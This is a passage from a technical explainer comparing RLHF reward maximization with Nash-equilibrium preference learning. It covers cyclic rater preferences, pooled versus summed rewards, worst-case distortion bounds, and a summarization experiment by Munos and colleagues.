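where r is the reward fitted to samples from π itself. This reward ranks responses by their win rates against π, as the equilibrium equation of the game does. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so if z wins more often against π than y does, by a margin g, the fitted reward of z is higher by at least 4g. The ratio π(y)/π(z) is therefore at most [μ(y)/μ(z)]·exp(−4g/β).

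As the penalty β goes to zero, only responses with the highest win rate against the policy can keep any probability. Since the policy wins half the time against itself, that highest win rate must be 1/2. No response therefore beats the limiting policy more than half the time, which makes it a Nash policy. Repeated refitting restores the agreement in this limit, even for cyclic preferences, but only if the process converges. With cyclic preferences, it may instead keep moving from one response to the next.

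### A near-tie among three types of rater

Munos and colleagues use a population with three types of rater to argue that the game reflects diverse preferences better than reward maximization does. Each type has a firm preference about one pair of responses and chooses at random within the other two pairs. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

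A rater without a firm preference contributes one half to a pair's preference probability, so

P(y2 ≻ y1) = 2/3 − ε/2, P(y1 ≻ y3) = 2/3 + ε/4 and P(y3 ≻ y2) = 2/3 + ε/4.

For small ε, these preferences form a cycle. Against the other two responses, y1 wins 1/2 + 3ε/8 of its comparisons on average, y2 wins 1/2 − 3ε/8, and y3 wins exactly half. So with uniform sampling, the fitted reward is highest for y1 when ε is positive and for y2 when ε is negative. As ε crosses zero, the policy that maximizes this reward without a penalty jumps from always choosing y2 to always choosing y1.

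The Nash policy again chooses each response with probability proportional to the preference margin between the other two, which gives 1/3 + ε/2 for y1 and y2 and 1/3 − ε for y3. At ε = 0.01, the probabilities are 33.8% for y1 and y2 and 32.3% for y3. The RLHF policy always chooses y1, which loses to y2 in 66% of comparisons.

A KL penalty removes the jump from RLHF as well. For small ε, the fitted rewards are about ε for y1, −ε for y2 and zero for y3. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.05 and a uniform μ, the policy gives y1 a probability of about 40%, y2 27% and y3 33%, and these probabilities change smoothly as ε crosses zero.

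The Nash policy isn't always smooth either. Kim and colleagues point out that when there are only two responses and they are nearly tied, both unpenalized methods always choose whichever is slightly ahead. The Nash policy is stable in the example from Munos and colleagues because the cycle forces it to mix responses.

Nor do the equilibrium probabilities follow the sizes of the groups. At ε = 0.1, they are as follows.

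| Type | Share of raters | Response it favours | Nash probability of that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | y2 | 38.3% |
| 2 | 38.3% | y1 | 38.3% |
| 3 | 38.3% | y3 | 23.3% |

As type 1 becomes rarer, the response it favours becomes more likely. With fewer raters preferring y2 to y1, the margin between those two shrinks, and the equilibrium puts less probability on y3. The Nash policy is more diverse than the RLHF policy, but its probabilities aren't proportional to the shares of the three types.

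No method that uses only P can achieve exact proportionality. Suppose half the raters rank y1 over y2 over y3 and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, and y1 and y3 are each the favourite of half the raters. If half instead rank y2 over y1 over y3 and the other half the reverse, every pair still splits evenly, but the favourites are y2 and y3. Kim and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can recover the shares of first choices from pairwise preferences alone. Their method finds which shares are compatible with P and chooses a policy close to them.

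### Summed rewards and pooled comparisons

Pairwise preferences also lose information about strength. In an example from Vojnović's network model, the first of three agents has weight 1/4 and the other two have 3/8 each. Each agent's preference data follows Bradley–Terry exactly.

| | Weight | Reward of y0 | Reward of y1 | Reward of y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/4 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 3/8 each | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
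| Weighted sum | | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The weighted sum of rewards is highest for y0. But the pooled comparisons favour y1, since

P(y1 ≻ y0) = (1/4)·σ(−6) + (3/4)·σ(1) ≈ 0.549.

The first agent's raters prefer y0 almost unanimously, but a preference probability can't exceed one, so their strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. Even an infinite reward for y0 would lower y1's majority by only 0.06 percentage points.

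Vojnović shows that the agents can reach either result, depending on how they interact. If each agent stays close to its neighbours' current policies and measures quality against a fixed standard, they all converge to y0. If they also compare their responses with their neighbours' current responses, they converge to y1.

Without a penalty, RLHF and the game both choose y1 in this example. In the pooled preferences, y1 beats y0 with probability 0.549 and y2 with probability 0.573, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also wins more often than y0 or y2 does against each of the three responses, so a reward fitted to the pooled comparisons is highest at y1 for every sampling distribution. The disagreement is between this choice and the one that maximizes the total of people's rewards. RLHF doesn't maximize that total because it can't be recovered from the pooled comparisons.

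Computing the log-odds within each group and then taking their weighted average would preserve the summed rewards. For y1 against y0, this average is (1/4)·(−6) + (3/4)·1 = −0.75, which equals the difference between the weighted sums and favours y0. Pooling the preferences first gives log-odds of +0.20, which favours y1. A log-odds payoff therefore recovers the summed rewards only if the developer knows which group each label came from and computes the log-odds before combining the groups.

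The sum ranks y0 above y1 when the first agent's weight exceeds 1/7 (about 14%), while the pooled comparisons do so only when it exceeds about 32%. With three equal weights, both rank y0 higher.

### Average utility in the worst case

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much average utility can be lost this way. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y' with probability σ(L·(u(y) − u(y'))), where L is the log-odds that a rater prefers a response of utility 1 to one of utility 0. L is written β in the paper, but it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy.

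Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a small minority gives response a a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the majority gives a zero and every other response a tiny utility. The minority can be just large enough that every pair splits evenly. If each rater supplies one comparison, the data then contain no sign that a is special, and with many responses a method chooses it only rarely. The average utility of a is higher than that of the others by a factor D, the inverse of the fraction of reward that, as noted earlier, the game is guaranteed to keep:

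D = (L/2)·(1 + e^(−L))/(1 − e^(−L)).

For example, if raters choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, then L ≈ 4.6 and D ≈ 2.34. If the majority's tiny utility is 0.01, a minority of 2.3% produces this case. Collecting several comparisons from each rater removes the bound only for methods that sometimes give a high probability to a response that loses to every other response. Neither RLHF nor the game gives such a response a high probability.

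The Nash policy's distortion is exactly D, so no method limited to one comparison per rater has a better worst case. The proof bounds the win probability by straight lines. For any two policies π and π',

P(π ≻ π') − 1/2 ≤ (L/4)·U(π) − [σ(L) − 1/2]·U(π'),

where U is average utility. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so with these as π and π' the right side can't be negative. The ratio of their utilities is then at most (L/4)/[σ(L) − 1/2], which equals D.

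For reward maximization without a penalty, the proof has to use the straight-line bound twice, because the fitted reward compares responses only through their win rates against ν, and this gives a guarantee of D². The true worst case is strictly above D. When L is large, it is at least about L, compared with about L/2 for the game.

| Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | L | Worst case for the Nash policy | Upper limit for reward maximization without a penalty |
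|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The gap becomes much larger when policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of μ. The Nash policy keeps the guarantee D because the best allowed policy is one of its possible opponents, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in L.

The paper's construction has three responses, a, b and c. In a version with L = 4.6, 96% of raters have utilities of 1/L ≈ 0.22 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, and the other 4% have utilities of 0, 1 and 0. The average utility is 0.21 for a and 0.04 for b, and raters prefer a to b 70% of the time. But a wins only 4.6% of its comparisons with c, while b wins 4.9% because the minority prefers b to c. If c makes up 99% of the sampled responses, the fitted reward ranks b above a.

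This wouldn't matter if the policy could choose c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose μ almost never produces c and divides its probability between a and b. With a cap of log 2 on the divergence, the policy can move freely between a and b but can't make c common. RLHF then puts almost all its probability on b, while the game puts almost all of it on a and achieves about five times the average utility. With L = 6.9 and a minority of 0.4%, the same construction raises that ratio to 36.

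The example depends on a large mismatch between ν and μ. The paper leaves open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from μ, as they often do in practice. It also proves that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any L. The fitted reward then still matches each response's win rate in the data, but these rates are no longer comparable because different responses faced different opponents. The paper raises the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to language models and deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

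The game has a better worst case, but it doesn't give higher average utility in every population. In the five-rater example, suppose the three raters who favour y3 value it at 1, y1 at 0.9 and y2 at 0, while the other two value y1 at 1, y2 at 0.5 and y3 at 0. With L = 20, the pooled majorities go in the same directions as before. The game chooses y3, with an average utility of 0.6, while a reward fitted to uniform comparisons leads to y1, with an average of 0.94. RLHF does better here because all five raters value y1 at 0.9 or more, whereas the game follows the narrow majority that prefers y3.

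### The summarization experiment

In 2024, Munos and colleagues published an early test of the game on a language model. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On a test set of high-confidence comparisons, the preference model agreed with the raters at best about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%.

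The gap between the preference model and the reward model is at most weak evidence of cyclic preferences. When the majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, any reward must get at least one of the three pairs wrong. If 6% of all triples were cyclic, even a perfect reward model would be wrong about the majority in at least 2% of pairs. That matches the observed gap, but the preference model also had the advantage of reading both summaries together. A test restricted to high-confidence comparisons also probably leaves out many of the close calls where cycles are most likely.

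Munos and colleagues then trained smaller summarization models from the same starting model for 10,000 steps. The game-trained models used the Nash-MD opponent with different weights on the starting model. Google's much larger PaLM 2 Large judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison.

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
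| 1/8 | 59.8% |
| 1/4 | 51.9% |
| 3/8 | 56.1% |
| 1/2 | 50.1% |
| 5/8 | 43.6% |
| 3/4 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points, so only two of the eight models clearly beat RLHF. The 59.8% reported earlier is the best of several results. It is also subject to the problems of unequal penalties (0.008 for the game and 0.05 for RLHF) and separately fitted models. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate how to implement the game, not to show that one method is superior. They did not tune the other training settings separately for each version of the game.

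The self-play model's score against RLHF depended heavily on the judge. It scored 0.741 under the learned preference model with the KL penalties included, where 0.5 would be a tie, but 48.9% with PaLM 2 as the judge. Some of this gap comes from the penalties, which lower the score of a model that has moved far from the starting model, and some may come from errors in the learned preferences.

The results also show that training stopped well short of the optimum. A model trained against the fixed starting model should, by definition, have the highest possible penalized score against it. That model scored 0.933, while the model trained with a weight of 1/8 scored 0.986 against the same opponent. The experiment therefore compared particular training runs, and the differences between them are weak evidence of how far apart the exact RLHF and Nash policies would be.
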